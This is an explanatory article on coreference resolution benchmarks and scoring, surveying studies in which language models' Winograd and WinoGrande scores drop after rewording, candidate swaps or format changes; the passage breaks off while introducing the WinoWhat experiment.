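# Why high coreference benchmark scores often do not survive small changes in the test, and how to check

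## What coreference is and how systems are scored on it

Coreference resolution is the task of working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person, thing or event. It is one of the older problems in natural language processing. SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd described in 1972, moved blocks around a simulated world in response to typed requests, and it had to work out what the pronouns in a request referred to before it could pick up the right block. Programs that translate, answer questions or extract facts from documents also need to resolve coreference.

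Researchers also use coreference to test general language understanding. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, traces this practice to the 1960s and explains its rationale that a reader who cannot tell whom "he" refers to has not understood the sentence. Porada also found that current language models do well on standard benchmarks but often fail after small changes to the test. Interpreting a high score therefore requires knowing what the test contains and how it is scored.

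A short passage is enough to introduce the vocabulary:

> Maria lent her bicycle to a colleague. He returned it the next day.

A *mention* is a stretch of text that refers to something. "Maria", "her", "her bicycle", "a colleague", "He", "it" and "the next day" are all mentions, and "her" is inside "her bicycle". An *antecedent* is the earlier mention that a pronoun refers back to, so the antecedent of "He" is "a colleague". A *cluster* is the full set of mentions of one entity. The passage has the clusters {Maria, her}, {her bicycle, it} and {a colleague, He}, while "the next day" stands alone. Grammar is mostly enough to match the pronouns here, since "He" cannot refer to a bicycle. If the colleague were a woman, though, the "She" in "She returned it" could refer to either person, and a reader would have to rely on knowing that borrowers return things.

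### Annotated documents

One way to test a system is to run it on documents in which people have already marked the clusters, and compare its clusters with theirs. The usual choice for English is OntoNotes, a large annotated corpus. *CoNLL-2012 Shared Task* (Pradhan, Moschitti and colleagues, 2012) used it for a competition with a fixed test set and fixed scoring. OntoNotes is attested text, meaning that people wrote or spoke it for ordinary purposes and annotators marked it afterwards. It consists of newswire, magazine articles, broadcasts, conversations, web pages and an English New Testament. The English part has 2,802 training, 343 development and 348 test documents, about 1.6 million words in all, according to *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models* (Porada, Olteanu and colleagues, 2023).

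A business story in the corpus begins "Elco Industries Inc. said it expects net income" to fall below an analyst's estimate. The next sentence has a new subject, "The Rockford, Ill. maker of fasteners", followed by another "it". All four mentions belong to one cluster. The pronouns are easy to link, but to link the two longer phrases, a system has to infer that Elco is the maker of fasteners, which the text never states outright.

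What counts as coreference depends partly on the annotation guidelines, which differ between corpora and tell annotators which expressions to link and how to mark them. The OntoNotes annotators could link a verb to a noun phrase for the same event, as with "grew" and "this growth". They did not mark the general "you" in "you never know". They also left out any mention that corefers with nothing else, so "the next day" in the passage above would have gone unmarked.

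A score over whole documents averages easy and hard cases, and the easy ones dominate. *Mind the GAP* (Webster, Recasens and colleagues, 2018) points out that simple cases in OntoNotes, such as a name repeated in the same form, greatly outnumber ambiguous pronouns, so a system can score well overall while handling those pronouns badly. The paper's GAP dataset isolates them in 4,454 short Wikipedia passages, each with a pronoun and two names of the same gender, for a total of 8,908 pronoun-name pairs. In one passage, Fujisawa joins Mari Motohashi's curling team and moves back to Kitami, "where she had spent her junior days". Here "she" refers to Fujisawa, who is the one moving back.

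When Webster and colleagues first extracted passages from Wikipedia, they got nine masculine pronouns for every feminine one. They balanced the two genders and also how often the first and second names are correct, so a system gains nothing by always picking the same position. The pronoun refers to neither name in 490 of the passages.

The score on GAP is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the system's links that are correct) and recall (the share of the true links that the system found). The best of the four ready-made systems tested in 2018 scored 64.7 on GAP's development set. The same system scored 63.4 on pronoun-name pairs from OntoNotes, the corpus its developers had trained it on. The system was therefore weak on pronouns even in familiar text, which its overall score did not show.

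### Winograd problems

The other family of tests uses short texts written for the purpose. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed them as an alternative to the Turing test because, they argued, answering correctly takes thought. Their best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The system has to work out that "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is replaced with "small", the answer becomes the suitcase.

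Each problem names two parties, contains a pronoun that could grammatically refer to either, and has a special word whose replacement reverses the answer. The special word is the most important feature because the two versions have the same word order and nearly the same vocabulary, so a program that relies on word order or vocabulary should get one version right and the other wrong. Levesque and colleagues also warned against problems that a reader can solve without considering the whole sentence. In "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", for example, "they" must refer to the women because pills cannot be pregnant.

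The collection began with 100 schemas and had grown to 285 items by 2020. Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches*, explain that several authors still report results on only the first 273 so that their results can be compared with earlier work. On a set of 273, each item changes the accuracy score by more than a third of a percentage point.

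By 2019 language models were scoring around 90% on variants of the challenge. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) built a much larger set, *WinoGrande*, to find out whether the models had acquired common sense or had found accidental regularities in the items. Crowd workers wrote pairs of sentences around a word taken from a randomly assigned how-to article, and three other workers checked each problem. WinoGrande has a blank where the original challenge has a pronoun. In one item Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, "so _ had less time to get ready for school". The answer is Robert, but changing "less" to "more" makes it Samuel.

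Sakaguchi and colleagues then filtered the problems by machine. They trained the language model RoBERTa further on 6,000 of the problems and used it to turn each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers. They then trained 64 very simple classifiers on random samples of these lists. A problem became a candidate for removal if at least three quarters of the predictions made for it when it was held out of training were right, because they assumed that such simple classifiers must be picking up a pattern in the dataset. They discarded up to 500 such problems at a time and repeated the process until too few qualified. This left 12,282 problems: 9,248 for training, 1,267 for development and 1,767 for testing. The full release has 43,972 problems because it adds most of the discarded ones back for training.

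As a side effect, the filter could remove one sentence of a pair and keep the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the problems left after filtering have no partner. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half, and adds that many of the sentences do not meet the original criteria for a Winograd schema. Only complete pairs can show whether a system reverses its answer when the special word changes.

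People score 94% on the filtered test set. The best model of 2019 scored 79.1%, and by 2022 the top entry on the public leaderboard had reached 91.2%. The test answers are not public, so researchers often report results on the 1,267 development items instead, as *WinoWhat* (2025) explains.

### From clusters to a single number

A system's score on Winograd problems is the share it answers correctly. Each problem has two candidates, so guessing gives 50%. Whole documents are harder to score because a system can place some members of a cluster correctly and misplace others, and there is more than one reasonable way to give partial credit.

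B³ (pronounced "B-cubed") gives the credit mention by mention. In the notation of *Narrowing the Modeling Gap* (2014), let K(m) be the true cluster that contains mention m and R(m) the cluster in which the system put it. Then

recall(m) = |R(m) ∩ K(m)| / |K(m)|

precision(m) = |R(m) ∩ K(m)| / |R(m)|

where the bars mean "number of mentions in". Recall is the share of m's true companions (counting m itself) that the system kept together with it, and precision is the share of its predicted companions that belong there. The overall figures are averages over all mentions.

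If the true clusters of a text's five mentions are {a, b, c} and {d, e}, a system that predicts {a, b} and {c, d, e} has put c in the wrong cluster.

| Mention | True cluster | Predicted cluster | Shared | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a, b, c | a, b | 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| b | a, b, c | a, b | 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| c | a, b, c | c, d, e | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| d | d, e | c, d, e | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
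| e | d, e | c, d, e | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.733** | **0.733** |

Since recall and precision are equal, B³ F1 is 0.733 as well.

CoNLL F1, the standard score for OntoNotes, is the unweighted mean of MUC F1, B³ F1 and CEAF F1. MUC counts links between mentions. Joining a cluster of n mentions takes n − 1 links, so the true clusters above have three links in total, and the prediction preserves two of them. Recall and precision are both 2/3, so MUC F1 is 0.667. CEAF compares whole clusters. It matches each true cluster with at most one predicted cluster and scores each match as twice the number of shared mentions divided by the combined size of the two clusters. Both matches here score 4/5, so CEAF F1 is 0.800. CoNLL F1 is the mean of 0.667, 0.733 and 0.800, which is 0.733.

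The three measures can disagree sharply. If the system had put all five mentions in one cluster, MUC would rise to 0.857, because that cluster keeps every true link, while B³ would fall to 0.684 and CEAF to 0.500. Averaging limits how much a system can gain from a weakness in any one measure, but it also means two systems that make quite different mistakes can get the same CoNLL F1. Porada notes that the average became standard after the 2012 competition without any empirical argument for it, and that researchers still dispute it.

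### Trained systems and prompted models

A trained coreference system is a language model with added components that find the mentions and decide which ones refer to the same thing. Its developers train the whole system on annotated documents, most often from the OntoNotes dataset. A prompted language model is a general model that gets no further training for the task. Its input contains the text, the task and sometimes a few solved examples.

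For a prompted model, the experimenter also has to choose a scoring rule, which turns the model's output into an answer that can be graded. One rule is to replace the pronoun with each candidate and pick the sentence to which the model assigns the higher probability. Another is to ask a question and read the reply. Prompted models are harder to evaluate on whole documents. In work from 2023 that Porada reviews, large models could compete with trained systems at grouping mentions that were already marked, but did worse when they also had to find the mentions. A 2024 study in the same review found that prompted models' answers often looked right on manual inspection but scored poorly on the standard benchmarks.

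Language models also differ in how they process text. An encoder model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, represents each word using the words both before and after it. A decoder model, such as those behind chat assistants, processes text from left to right and produces it one piece at a time. In the trophy sentence, the decisive word, "big", comes after the pronoun "it". An encoder can therefore include "big" in its representation of "it", while a decoder can't and has to connect the two words later, when it answers.

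### What a drop in score can mean

Some changes to a test should not affect the correct answer. Porada's example is to replace "Robert" with "my friend" in the WinoGrande item, since the friend who got up at nine still has less time before school. Turning a fill-in-the-blank problem into a question should not affect the answer either. A system that answers the two versions of an item differently must be wrong on at least one of them. The natural measure is stability, the share of items on which the system's answer stays the same. Accuracy is a poor substitute. If a system gets 80 of 100 two-choice problems right both before and after they are reworded, it may still have changed its answer on as many as 40, with 20 going from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. Stability does not measure correctness, however, and a system that always picks the first name is perfectly stable but no better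 than chance.

A drop in score after rewording is evidence that the system depended on the particular words, provided the new version preserves the answer and reads as naturally as the old one. A drop after a change of format is harder to interpret. The system may have lacked the ability to resolve coreference and scored well because of some quirk of the first format, or it may have the ability but fail to show it in the second.

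A drop in score is harder to interpret when the material itself changes, as when a system trained mostly on news has to read novels, or when pronouns replace repeated names. The items and their answers are new, so they cannot be compared one by one with the old ones. The new texts may be harder for people as well as machines, or the annotators may have followed different guidelines, in which case the system loses marks for following the rules it learned. Researchers need to rule out these confounds (other factors that changed at the same time and could explain the result) before they can attribute the drop to a failure to generalise.

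Finally, the comparison between systems can change while the test stays the same. If a new system beats an old one but also uses a newer language model, the language model is a confound, and retraining both systems on the same one may shrink the gap. That would reduce the credit due to the new design, but would not necessarily mean that either system had become less accurate. Scores can also change with the scoring program. *Scoring Coreference Partitions of Predicted Mentions* (Pradhan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) reports that research groups used different versions of B³ for outputs whose mentions did not match the annotators'. For a true cluster {a, b, c} and a predicted cluster {a, b, d}, one version gave a precision of 1.00, another 0.556, and the original definition 0.444. When Pradhan and colleagues rescored the unchanged answers from the 2011 and 2012 competitions by the original definition,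 the B³ scores fell considerably but the ranking hardly changed.

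## Experiments that reword a problem and keep its answer

To test whether a system depends on how problems are worded, an experimenter can reword each problem without changing the pronoun's antecedent, run the system on both versions and compare the answers item by item.

Two numbers describe the result. One is stability, the share of items that get the same answer both times. The other is the accuracy change over the n items that exist in both versions:

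accuracy change = (right answers on the rewritten versions − right answers on the originals) / n

Both scores have to cover only the items that exist in both versions. Some sentences, for example, have no passive form. If those sentences are easier than the rest, including them in the original score would make the passive version look harder than it is.

Accuracy and stability both matter, because accuracy can stay nearly the same while individual answers change. In *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*, Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) inserted a relative clause into 283 Winograd problems. BERT's accuracy barely changed, from 61.75% on the full original set of 285 to 62.19% on the rewritten problems. But its stability was 83.75%, which means it changed its answer on 46 problems.

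In a two-choice test, accuracy also limits stability. If a system is right on a share p of the items before the change and a share q after it, stability is at least |p + q − 1| and at most 1 − |p − q|. A system that is right 95% of the time on both versions must therefore have a stability of at least 90%, while one that is right 60% of the time on both could have a stability from 20% to 100%. A difference in stability between a strong system and a weak one may only reflect their difference in accuracy.

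### Swapping the two candidates

In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) swapped the two candidates in Winograd problems. In one problem, Emma does not pass the ball to Janie "although she saw that she was open", and the first "she" is Emma. After the swap, Janie has the ball, so the answer changes to Janie but is still the player with the ball.

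A system that relies on the meaning of the sentence should therefore switch names. Trichelair and colleagues called the share of items on which it does so "consistency", meaning that the answer keeps the same role in the sentence. A system that picks Emma both times because of the name itself would get no credit for consistency.

Many problems stop making sense when the two candidate answers are swapped. For example, a sentence about a man who broke both ankles and walks with crutches would become one about a man who broke both crutches and walks with ankles. Three native English speakers judged every sentence, and Trichelair and colleagues kept the 131 of 273 problems that all three accepted.

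| System | Accuracy on originals (%) | Accuracy after swap (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single language model | 55.0 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| 14 language models combined | 63.4 | 53.4 | 44.3 |
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 54.2 | 54.2 | 26.7 |
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters | 62.6 | 55.0 | 45.0 |
| Knowledge Hunter | 58.8 | 58.8 | 90.1 |

The combination of 14 models had been one of the strongest systems of its day, but its score fell close to chance after the swap. The larger GPT-2 did better under a second scoring rule. It scored 67.9% before the swap and 61.8% after it, with 63.4% consistency.

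The small GPT-2 had the same accuracy on both versions, 71 of 131 problems (54%), but this hid how often it gave the same name regardless of the version. It switched names on only 35 of the 131 problems. On the other 96 it gave the same name twice, and because the correct name differs between versions, it must have been right once and wrong once. These counts imply that it solved both versions of just 23 problems, or 18%.

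A system can be consistent without being good at the task. Knowledge Hunter, a rule-based program, uses search engines to look for evidence. It leaves the candidates' names out of its queries, so swapping the names can affect its results only when it finds no evidence and has to guess. It was by far the most consistent system, but it still got four in ten problems wrong.

Trichelair and colleagues reported no human scores for the swapped sentences, so their results don't show whether people would also get some of them wrong.

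### Seven kinds of rewording

Abdou and colleagues collected human answers alongside the models' answers and tried seven changes instead of one. They started from the 285-item version of the Winograd set and wrote the new versions by hand, except for names and synonyms, which they drew at random. One original reads "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." The changes put the sentence into the present tense, gave each man a companion, turned the men into women, made the verb passive, inserted a relative clause after "Sid", added the adverb "diligently", or replaced the names with others of the same gender. In every version, whoever explained the theory is still the one who failed to convince. The seven changes produced 1,760 rewritten problems in total.

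Three of the models, BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, had no training for the task. Two others were fine-tuned for it: a BERT on 2.4 million automatically generated pronoun examples and 1,322 hand-written ones, and a RoBERTa on about 40,000 WinoGrande problems. The human scores use the majority answer of three crowd workers on each problem. Each cell below gives accuracy and then stability, in percent.

| Change | Problems | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa | BERT, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | People |
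|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 285 | 62 | 65 | 70 | 72 | 88 | 98 |
| Tense | 281 | 62 / 89 | 60 / 82 | 69 / 91 | 70 / 90 | 89 / 96 | 97 / 97 |
| Number | 253 | 57 / 69 | 62 / 69 | 64 / 77 | 71 / 83 | 89 / 94 | 94 / 95 |
| Gender | 155 | 57 / 88 | 63 / 66 | 54 / 61 | 75 / 90 | 86 / 97 | 92 / 93 |
| Voice | 220 | 64 / 80 | 58 / 70 | 67 / 79 | 66 / 80 | 84 / 91 | 92 / 91 |
| Relative clause | 283 | 62 / 84 | 63 / 78 | 69 / 84 | 64 / 82 | 87 / 92 | 91 / 91 |
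| Adverb | 283 | 61 / 92 | 64 / 85 | 70 / 90 | 72 / 93 | 89 / 95 | 95 / 96 |
| Synonym or new name | 285 | 59 / 68 | 61 / 71 | 58 / 69 | 71 / 86 | 89 / 96 | 96 / 96 |
| **Average of the changes** | | 60 / 81 | 62 / 75 | 64 / 79 | 70 / 85 | 88 / 95 | 94 / 94 |

The models without task training changed their answers most often when the words for the two candidates changed. RoBERTa gave a different answer on 60 of the 155 problems in which the characters changed gender, and on 89 of the 285 with a synonym or a new name. Neither change affects the correct answer. Adding an adverb, which keeps the words for the candidates the same, changed about a tenth of RoBERTa's answers.

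Fine-tuning on WinoGrande removed most of this sensitivity. The fine-tuned RoBERTa was as stable as the human majority vote, though still less accurate. *You are grounded!* (2020) reports a similar result for test sentences with slots for two names. The choice of names hardly affected most models fine-tuned on WinoGrande but clearly affected models fine-tuned on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. WinoGrande may have this effect because it contains thousands of sentences in which the names are interchangeable.

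Abdou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on WinoGrande training sets of five sizes. With 160 or 640 problems, it scored close to chance. With 2,558, it did far better than RoBERTa without fine-tuning, and beyond about 10,000 the gains were small. Both fine-tuned models remained least stable on passives and relative clauses, which an automatic parser found in only about 5% and 6.5% of WinoGrande problems, respectively. This pattern fits the idea that fine-tuning makes a model stable mainly against the kinds of variation in its training data. It does not prove this, because those two constructions were also among the hardest for people, who had no training on the problems.

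A model can also be highly stable while ignoring the word that decides the answer. In one Winograd pair, Alice looks for her friend Jade in a crowd and spots her quickly, either because "she" always has good luck or because "she" always wears a red turban. "She" is Alice in the first version and Jade in the second, but BERT gave Alice a much higher probability in both. Abdou and colleagues compared the 15% of problems on which BERT most strongly preferred the right candidate with the 15% on which it most strongly preferred the wrong one. At least half of the problems in the two groups came from pairs like this, with one version in each group. If a rewording leaves such a preference in place, the model scores as perfectly stable on both versions.

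### Are people affected too?

People also make mistakes when a sentence becomes longer or more awkward, and a rewrite may accidentally change the meaning. If either of these explained the changed answers, the changes would show little about language models in particular.

The objection looks strong if we compare changes in accuracy. Across the seven changes, people lost 3.8 points on average, with their error rate rising from about 2% to nearly 6%. BERT lost 1.3 points, XLNet 2.8 and the fine-tuned RoBERTa 1.1. Only the RoBERTa without task training lost more than people, at 5.2.

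But BERT's score had little room to fall, because it started less than 12 points above the 50% expected from guessing, while people started 48 points above it. As a share of that margin, people lost about 8%, BERT 11%, XLNet 19% and RoBERTa without fine-tuning 26%. The fine-tuned RoBERTa lost 3%. Abdou and colleagues do not choose between these measures, which seems right, since no single figure is fair both to those who score near 100% and to those who score near chance.

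People's advantage seems clearer on stability, where they score 94% and the three models without task training score 75% to 81%. But the human figure adds almost no information beyond their accuracy, because a group that gets 98% right before the change and 94% after cannot score below 92% on stability. The majority vote also helps people, because it hides a dissenting worker on roughly one problem in six. The models' figures are more informative. RoBERTa's accuracy would have allowed stability of about 95%, but it reached 79%.

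People's accuracy also depended on the kind of change. It was lowest on relative clauses, passives and changes of gender, and a new name hardly affected it. The gender changes make it hard to divide people neatly from machines, because people had trouble with them too. The workers agreed unanimously on 78% of the gender problems, against 82% or 83% for every other kind, and took 19 seconds per problem, compared with 15 for an original.

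To check whether the rewording had altered the problems' meaning, Abdou and colleagues had three linguistics students re-examine the 99 rewritten problems that the crowd had got wrong. The students found 10 too ambiguous to answer and got 22 of the other 89 wrong, which leaves 32 doubtful problems out of 1,760, or less than 2%. Only two of the doubtful problems involved a change of gender, far too few to account for the 60 answers that RoBERTa changed on problems of that kind. Twelve involved relative clauses, and these could explain at most about a quarter of the 46 answers that BERT changed there.

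However, a problem that people can solve may still read oddly. The relative-clause version of the Sid sentence begins "Sid, which we had seen on the discussion panel with Chris". It uses "which" for a person and introduces a third man. If a model gets that sentence wrong, the cause could be the length, the bad grammar or the extra person. The rewrites also weakened, on average, the word associations that favour the right answer, which could lower a model's score even if it handles new wording well. The workers only had to pick an antecedent, so there are no naturalness ratings to separate these causes.

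So the objection is valid for some of the individual changes and for careless comparisons of accuracy. But it does not explain why changing names or gender altered a third or more of RoBERTa's answers when nearly all the new problems remained clear to human readers.

### Larger language models

BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019, and their scores are now history. The tests of later models are less tidy.

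*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) covers five rewordings of the Winograd set. Without any solved examples in its input, gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind the early ChatGPT, scored 66.1% on the originals. It scored 64.8% with the names swapped, 62.6% with a switch between active and passive voice, and 59.2% with an added relative clause. The reported spread around these scores is two to four points, so only the drop from the relative clause stands out. In a companion test, *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (2023), the older text-davinci-003 did no better than BERT, although it is much larger and was used by prompting alone. Both models scored 62% on the originals and lost two or three points when a relative clause was added.

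People have sometimes used *EvoGrad* (Sun and Emami, 2024) as evidence that language models fail when problems are slightly reworded. The dataset began with 14 sentences from the Winograd set and WinoGrande. People altered these one word at a time to make 182 problems, ChatGPT helped expand the set to 1,414, and automatic synonym replacement brought the total to 3,691. On a validation set of 526 problems, GPT-3.5 scored 65.0% with 30 solved examples in its input, while three human annotators averaged 92.8%.

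Many of the rewrites change the correct answer, so the gap, though real, does not measure sensitivity to wording. In one original, someone pours water from a bottle into a cup "until _ was full", and the answer is the cup. In a rewritten version the blank "was empty", and the answer is the bottle. Sun and Emami also chose starting sentences that every model under test already got right, so scores started at 100% and any set of rewrites would show a fall. The 3,691 rewrites are variations on only 14 sentences, so they cover a much narrower range of problems than 3,691 unrelated sentences would.

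Sun and Emami also proposed a measure called error depth. The depth of a rewritten sentence is the number of words that differ from the original, and error depth is the average depth of the sentences that a model gets wrong. If a model fails on two sentences with five changed words and one with six, its error depth is (5 + 5 + 6) / 3 = 5.33. A higher figure should mean that the model tolerates more changes before it fails. But the formula leaves out the sentences the model gets right, so a model that failed on every sentence would score the average depth of the dataset. In the published results for models fine-tuned on WinoGrande, for example, RoBERTa had the best accuracy on WinoGrande, 76.1%, but the lowest error depth, about 6.4 on the largest set. ALBERT, another encoder model, had 64.6% accuracy and an error depth of about 7.7.

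*Concept-Reversed Winograd Schema Challenge* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2024) kept the reasoning in each problem the same but replaced the nouns with misleading ones. "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak" became a sentence about a bodybuilder who couldn't lift a frail senior. The person lifting is still the weak one, but the word "frail" makes the senior seem like the answer. Given no solved example, GPT-4 scored 85.9% on the original set and 53.9% on the human-written rewrites. One solved example raised those scores to 91.9% and 76.5%.

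This is the largest drop in any of these experiments, but several features of the design inflate it. Han and colleagues looked for nouns that would make another model, Flan-T5, fail, and found them for only 101 of the 273 questions. The score on the originals, however, covers all 273. They gave no human accuracy for the rewrites, and a bodybuilder too weak to lift a frail senior might make a person hesitate too. The effect of a single example also suggests that much of the failure came from how GPT-4 approached the task, since one example is unlikely to have taught it the common sense that the questions require. Even with that example, GPT-4's score still fell by 15 points, and accidental word associations are the most likely explanation.

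Comparing results across these studies is risky even for a single model. Han and colleagues measured 73.9% for gpt-3.5-turbo on the original problems with no solved examples, compared with 66.1% in the previous year's test. That 7.8-point difference is larger than the loss from any of the five rewordings in the earlier test.

There appear to be few published results on reworded Winograd problems for models from 2025 and 2026, including reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. *WinoWhat*, a 2025 corpus of paraphrased WinoGrande sentences, is the closest match. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on five paraphrases of each question from six other benchmarks, mostly about science, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Scores fell significantly, but the ranking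 of the models stayed fairly stable. The researchers left out WinoGrande because its questions offer two options and their set-up needed four. The strongest models they tested date from 2024, so neither their results nor the GPT-4 figures predict how a current model would do.

### From "person" to "dentist"

The answer to the trophy problem depends on plausibility, because a suitcase that is too big would not stop a trophy from fitting. If a model's plausibility judgments change with small changes of wording, its choice of antecedent might change too. Porada, Suleman and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Event Plausibility with Consistent Conceptual Abstraction*, tested plausibility judgments without pronouns. They replaced one word in a simple event with a more general or more specific one, and found that a model could rate "a person breathing" as plausible and "a dentist breathing" as implausible.

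Each event consisted of a subject, a verb and an object, such as "dentist, breathe, helium". Porada and colleagues extracted 3.3 million of these from Wikipedia and fine-tuned RoBERTa to distinguish them from scrambled ones such as "bus, ride, bus". They compared its scores with human judgements on two collections, 3,062 physical events and 5,096 events from games of Twenty Questions. They used WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, to find more general words.

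Their measures of inconsistency look at three neighbouring steps in that hierarchy. Plausibility should rise towards the most fitting level and then fall, as it does from "penguin flies" to "bird flies" to "animal flies". If a model gives the three steps the scores a₁, a₂ and a₃, the first measure is

δ = (a₁ + a₃)/2 − a₂, or zero if this is negative

and its average over all such triples is the Concavity Delta. Scores of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6 would give a δ of 0.5, because the middle step drops far below its neighbours. The second measure, the Local Extremum Rate, is the share of triples in which the middle score is either higher than both neighbours or lower than both. Some such cases are legitimate, including the peak at "bird", so a sensible model would score low but not necessarily zero.

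| Model | Concavity Delta (physical events / Twenty Questions) | Local Extremum Rate (same order) | Agreement with people (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa without fine-tuning | 0.13 / 0.12 | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.56 / 0.57 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.09 / 0.08 | 0.52 / 0.51 | 0.64 / 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned, with the hierarchy as extra input | 0.08 / 0.07 | 0.52 / 0.51 | 0.64 / 0.66 |
| Fine-tuned, using the highest score in the hierarchy | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.67 / 0.74 |

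Agreement here is the chance that the model ranks a random plausible event above a random implausible one, so guessing would score 0.5. Random scores would give a Local Extremum Rate of two thirds, because the second of three different scores in random order is the highest or the lowest two times out of three. RoBERTa without fine-tuning was therefore about as erratic as random numbers, and fine-tuning improved it only modestly.

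The last model defines an event's plausibility as the highest score given to the event or any more general version of it, so "a dentist breathes" gets the high score of "a person breathes". Its near-perfect consistency is expected, because it uses the same hierarchy as the consistency measures. Its better agreement with people is more informative, because the human judgements did not depend on WordNet. This improvement suggests that inconsistency had made the ordinary model somewhat less accurate.

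However, plausibility does not always carry over between general and specific words. Porada and colleagues point out that a person can give birth but a man cannot, and that a baby fits in a shoebox but a person in general does not. The automatic choice of word senses also caused problems, such as treating "dog" in "dog, cook, turkey" as a contemptible person. Without human scores on the two measures, nobody knows how much of the inconsistency a careful reader would share.

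Porada presents the same experiment and figures in chapter 6 of the thesis, which is dated November 2025 and appeared online in February 2026. The newest model tested is still the base-sized RoBERTa from 2019. Porada cites later work in which larger models such as GPT-3.5 sometimes exceeded the agreement between people on these two collections, but that work measured accuracy and does not show whether the models' answers are consistent. According to *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025), language model predictions still do not reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones.

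The experiment is indirect evidence about coreference. It is most relevant to Winograd problems and other cases where grammar allows two candidates, and barely relevant to a repeated name or a pronoun with only one possible antecedent. Even when there are two candidates, a full sentence supplies context that "dentist, breathe, helium" lacks, and the model only has to score the correct reading higher than the other. A direct test would give the same model a set of Winograd problems and, separately, the pair of events it has to choose between in each problem, then check whether it fails on the same ones.

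## Experiments that change the question format or the scoring rule

An experimenter can also keep a problem's wording and change the question format or the scoring rule, and either change can greatly affect the score. In two of the experiments below, changing the format raised the same model's score by about 20 points.

### Five ways to pose and mark one problem

"Paul tried to call George on the phone, but he wasn't available" is one of the Winograd problems, and "he" is George. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, put each name in the pronoun's place and compared the probabilities that a language model gave the results. They tried two rules. If A is the text before the pronoun, B the text after it and c a candidate, then

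full score = P(A, c, B)

partial score = P(B | A, c)

The full score is the probability of the whole sentence. The partial score is P(B | A, c), the probability of the words after the candidate (B) given the candidate (c) and the words before it (A). Since A is the same for both candidates, the full score ranks them by P(c | A) × P(B | A, c). The extra factor, P(c | A), is the probability the model assigns to the candidate before it has processed the words that decide the answer.

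The probability a model gives each name can outweigh its correct judgment about the words that follow. Suppose that after "but" the model gives "Paul" a probability of 0.06 and "George" 0.02, because the sentence so far is about what Paul did. Suppose also that "wasn't available" gets 0.001 after "Paul" and 0.002 after "George". The partial rule compares only the second pair of probabilities and correctly picks George. The full rule multiplies each of them by the probability of the name, which gives 0.00006 for Paul and 0.00004 for George, so it picks Paul. Trinh and Le's system made this mistake on this sentence under the full rule but not under the partial rule.

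The difference between the two rules was small overall. On the 273 Winograd problems, one of Trinh and Le's models scored 53.8% under the full rule and 56.4% under the partial rule, a gap of seven problems. The order reversed on a set of 60 other pronoun problems, where the model scored 60.0% under the full rule and 53.3% under the partial rule. Trinh and Le attribute the reversal to the small size of that set, but the gap on the larger set could be chance too.

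Another option is to compare the probabilities of the candidates themselves. A model that reads from left to right can use only the words before the candidate, so the sentence has to end with the blank: "Paul tried to call George on the phone, but the one who wasn't available was _." Unlike under the partial rule, the model scores different words for each candidate, so the result also depends on how common and how long each candidate is. A phrase such as "the brown suitcase" tends to get a lower probability than "the trophy" just because it has more words.

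Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing language models, describe the usual corrections. Experimenters divide the logarithm of the probability by the candidate's length, in characters or in tokens (the word pieces a model processes), or they compare the probability with the one the candidate gets when the question is missing:

ln( P(c | question) / P(c | no question) )

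This last correction removes a general bias toward common words. Gu and colleagues apply none of these corrections to WinoGrande, because the scored words there are identical for both candidates. That reason no longer holds if the blank moves to the end, because the scored words then differ.

In a multiple-choice format, the prompt lists both candidates with the labels A and B, and the experimenter compares the probabilities the model gives the two letters. The model has to match a letter to a name as well as resolve the pronoun. In a free-answer format, the prompt is a question such as "What does 'he' refer to?", and a program searches the reply for the right name. A strict search would reject the correct reply "the man Paul phoned" because it doesn't contain that name.

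In the remaining format, the model copies out a whole document and labels every mention with a cluster number, and a program computes CoNLL F1 from the labels. The score depends on whether the model copies accurately and keeps its numbering consistent, as well as on whether it links the right mentions.

Replacing the pronoun also removes information. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that the blank makes WinoGrande no easier to model than a pronoun would, which is reasonable for problems where both names fit the pronoun. In ordinary text, however, "she" or "they" often rules out a candidate, and a blank removes that clue. For this reason, Porada and Cheung (2024) left substitution out of their comparison of four prompts in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*.

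### Moving the blank to the end

*WinoWhat* is the largest recent experiment of this kind on a coreference benchmark. Ine Gevers and colleagues at the University of Antwerp rewrote the 1,267 development items of WinoGrande so that the blank came last. The item about Robert and Samuel could end with "the one who had less time to get ready for school was _".

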